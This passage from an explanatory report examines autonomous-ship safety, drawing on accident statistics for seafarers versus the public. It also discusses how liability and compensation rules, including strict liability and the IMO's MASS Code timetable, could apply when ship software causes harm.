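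Two gaps in the study matter particularly for Scherer's claim. It covered only accidents that happened, so it missed those that crews prevented. It also left out deliberate attacks and treated each accident separately, so it could not show what happens when one flaw or intruder affects a whole fleet.

The study also did not measure how much the consequences would change. If the number of accidents fell by 40%, the average accident would have to become about 67% worse before total harm increased. A few very bad fires could make the average that much worse, but the study cannot show whether they would.

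### Risk to crews and risk to everyone else

De Vos and colleagues analysed 14,887 serious accidents between 2000 and 2018 involving conventional cargo ships, fishing vessels and service ships such as tugs. These accidents killed 3,306 people and destroyed 1,724 ships.

Navigation accidents (collisions, groundings and contacts with other objects) made up 44% of the accidents, but only 30% of the ship losses and 21% of the deaths. About 11 people died per 100 navigation accidents, compared with 31 per 100 accidents of other kinds. Autonomous navigation would therefore address the most frequent kind of accident more than the deadliest kind.

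De Vos and colleagues compared two ways autonomy could save lives. In one, ships sail without crews but have as many accidents as before. In the other, crews stay aboard and software prevents every navigation accident.

| Ships affected | Lives saved a year if nobody is aboard | Lives saved a year if the crew stays and no navigation accidents happen |
|---|---|---|
| Cargo ships under 120 metres | 83 | 22 |
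| All cargo ships | 121 | 27 |
| All ships in the study | 174 | 36 |

Taking people off ships saves far more lives than perfect navigation does. It would also prevent deaths that are missing from the table. Of 696 deaths the European Maritime Safety Agency recorded between 2011 and 2018, 308 came from workplace accidents, such as falls, rather than accidents to the ship itself.

These figures are good evidence about the safety of seafarers, but much weaker evidence about public risk. The study counts deaths among people aboard the ships, so removing everyone reduces the deaths to zero. It also excludes passenger ships. Removing the Dali's crew would not have saved the six road workers. Seafarers also understand the dangers of their ships better than most people ashore and have some control over those dangers, so the risk to a crew is a poor example of what Huber meant.

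The two kinds of risk can move in opposite directions. If all cargo ships sailed without crews, there would still be 53 deaths a year on fishing and service vessels, about nine of them from navigation accidents. If the crewless ships were so bad at avoiding other vessels that those nine deaths doubled, the total would be 62, still almost two thirds below the present 174. A government that looked only at the total would conclude that shipping had become much safer, even though crews on fishing and service vessels were twice as likely to die in a navigation accident.

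De Vos and colleagues also assumed that autonomous ships would not have more accidents than conventional ones, because regulators would not accept ships that did. This assumption is sensible for estimating benefits, and it matches the MASS Code's general standard. But it assumes the answer to the question Scherer raised, so the study is not evidence against him on that point.

### What newer studies add

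De Vos, Pruyn and Hekkenberg (2022) estimated in *Quantification of the risk reduction potential of autonomous navigation* that navigation accidents involving cargo ships cost €1.5 billion to €2.5 billion a year, or €45,000 to €75,000 per ship. Autonomous navigation could save that much only if it prevented every such accident. If it prevented half, it would save about €22,500 to €37,500 per ship each year, which the owner would have to weigh against the cost of the equipment.

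The estimate includes lost ships and cargo, repairs, spills and deaths, but it doesn't list damage to bridges, quays or other property ashore, so it has the same gap as the count of deaths. One accident like the Dali's could cost outsiders a great deal without changing the estimate much.

In *Assessing the Impact of Autonomous Vessels on the Navigational Safety of Maritime* (2023), researchers at Imperial College London combined accident data with interviews of experts from different parts of the industry. They predicted fewer accidents because less would depend on human action, and the experts agreed. The researchers also discussed cyberattacks and inadequate regulation as obstacles. The experts' agreement carries some weight, but they were forecasting and had little more experience of large autonomous ships than anyone else.

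It will take a long time to learn from experience whether autonomous ships are more dangerous than crewed ones. De Vos and colleagues' figures imply a world fleet of roughly 33,000 cargo ships, and in an earlier study they found about 343 serious navigation accidents a year. Even if all of them had involved cargo ships, the rate would be about one per 100 ship-years. By the rule of three, autonomous ships would have to sail about 300 ship-years without such an accident to show that they were no worse, which would take Japan's four ships 75 years.

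A clean record would be even weaker evidence about shared failures, which might be rare but affect hundreds of ships, because four ships are too few to show what would happen to 200. Better evidence would have to come from tests that give every ship in a simulated fleet the same fault, and from accident statistics that count harm to outsiders separately and record how many ships each cause affected.

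### Who pays when nobody is at fault

Scherer warned that people harmed by a risk they could not avoid might get no compensation. If courts decided that a learning machine's experiences had made its behaviour unforeseeable, they might consider it unfair to hold the designers liable.

The Comité Maritime International (2024), which works to make maritime law uniform across countries, examined this problem in a paper for the IMO's Legal Committee. Some victims are already well protected, because international conventions make shipowners strictly liable for certain pollution, for removing wrecks, and for the death or injury of passengers. Under strict liability, victims do not have to prove negligence. The Comité expects these conventions to apply to autonomous ships too.

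Under a 1910 convention, ships share the cost of a collision according to their fault. For most other damage, too, a victim normally has to show that the owner, or someone working for the owner, was negligent. If nobody was, the victim generally bears the loss. English law calls such an event an "inevitable accident".

Victims of accidents with conventional ships are sometimes unable to prove that anyone was at fault, and automation could make this more common. For example, a fishing boat might suffer €400,000 of damage because an autonomous ship's software misjudged its course. The ship's owner had chosen a certified system and kept it updated, and the remote operator was watching but received incomplete information from the ship. Hundreds of programmers may have worked on the software years earlier, each taking reasonable care. The fishing boat's owner might be unable to prove that any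 of these people was at fault, even though the software was clearly wrong.

The owner of the boat could also sue the software's manufacturer. Many countries have strict liability for defective products, but the claimant must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. Some countries excuse a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence could help a company whose neural network failed in a way nobody had seen before.

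Even the rules that apply may change during a voyage. If an officer is steering at noon and the software is in sole control at one o'clock, the same mistake could be negligence at noon and nobody's fault an hour later. The victim would have to find out which mode the ship was in when the mistake happened.

The Comité Maritime International discussed several ways to deal with this, without recommending one. The table applies them to the fishing boat.

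| Rule | Who would bear the €400,000 loss |
|---|---|
| Leave the law as it is | Probably the boat's owner, though some countries would treat the software fault as the ship's fault |
| Presume that the ship was at fault | The ship's owner, unless the owner proves reasonable care or shows that an outsider was responsible |
| Count a defect as fault | The ship's owner, if the ship was less safe than other mariners were entitled to expect |
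| Make the ship's owner strictly liable | The ship's owner, subject to any exceptions |

Under any of these rules, the shipowner could normally limit its total payment according to the ship's tonnage. Shipyards and software companies generally have no such right, so moving liability from owners to manufacturers would also disrupt current insurance arrangements.

### For and against strict liability

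The main argument for strict liability is that the owner profits from the technology and is best placed to prevent accidents. The owner can choose another supplier, pay for more tests or keep a crew aboard, while the fishing boat's skipper can do none of these things. Strict liability would also spare victims having to investigate software they cannot inspect. The Comité Maritime International considered strict liability in some respects the most clear-cut option.

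It also raised serious objections. If two ships behave identically, it seems unfair to make one owner pay only because a computer was steering. For example, a conventional ship might suddenly turn in front of an autonomous ship that is keeping its course and speed as the collision regulations require. An exception for the victim's own mistakes could solve that case, but the autonomous ship's owner would still have to prove things that other owners would not. Owners might also be tempted to hide that the software had been in charge.

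Another difficulty is deciding which ships the rule should cover. The same ship may operate autonomously for part of a voyage and have an officer steering for the rest. A rule for all technical failures on any ship would avoid this problem, but courts would then have to separate technical failures from human ones, which is often hard. In 1997, the IMO turned down a still broader scheme that would have covered all harm that ships cause to third parties.

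The fairness objection is strongest when two ships collide. It is much weaker when the victim is on a bridge or a quay, because these structures cannot move into a ship's path. A rule limited to people and property ashore would protect those with the least control over the danger and avoid most arguments about which ship was more at fault. It would not help the fishing boat, for which a presumption of fault might be a reasonable compromise. Concealment also seems manageable if ships must keep tamper-proof records of who or what was in control.

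Under any of these rules, a failure shared by many ships could leave victims uncompensated. If each failure in the 200-ship example caused €1 million of damage, both fleets would cost their insurers an average of €200,000 a day. But the insurer of the autonomous fleet would face claims of €200 million at once and might be unable to pay them all. Insurers can usually rely on ships having accidents at different times, so they would have to charge more or hold larger reserves for ships that run the same software.

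The IMO has not chosen between the options. In March 2025 its Legal Committee revised its timetable for autonomous ships to match the safety committee's dates, according to *Report from IMO’s Legal Committee (LEG 112)* by IUMI, the marine insurers' association. In April 2026 the Legal Committee revised the timetable again but rejected a proposal to set up a working group at its next session. The committee thought this premature until the safety committee had made more progress on the voluntary MASS Code, according to the *LEG 113 meeting summary* (2026) by LISCR, the company that runs Liberia's ship registry.

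The safety committee adopted the Code the following month, so that reason for waiting has largely gone. The law firm Hill Dickinson's *IMO adopts international safety code for autonomous shipping* (2026) notes that the Code does not address liability. The master's overall responsibility under the Code does not solve the problem, because a master can be responsible for a ship without having been negligent.

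A convention on hazardous cargoes may soon narrow one gap in compensation. Four more countries ratified it in April 2026, bringing the number of parties to 12. If those countries receive enough of the cargo it covers, the convention will take effect on 30 November 2027 at the earliest, according to Bureau Veritas' *IMO Legal Committee 113th (LEG 113) Summary Report* (2026). Someone injured by chemicals that leaked after an autonomous ship ran aground could then claim without proving fault, but a fisherman whose boat the same ship had run down would usually still have to prove it.
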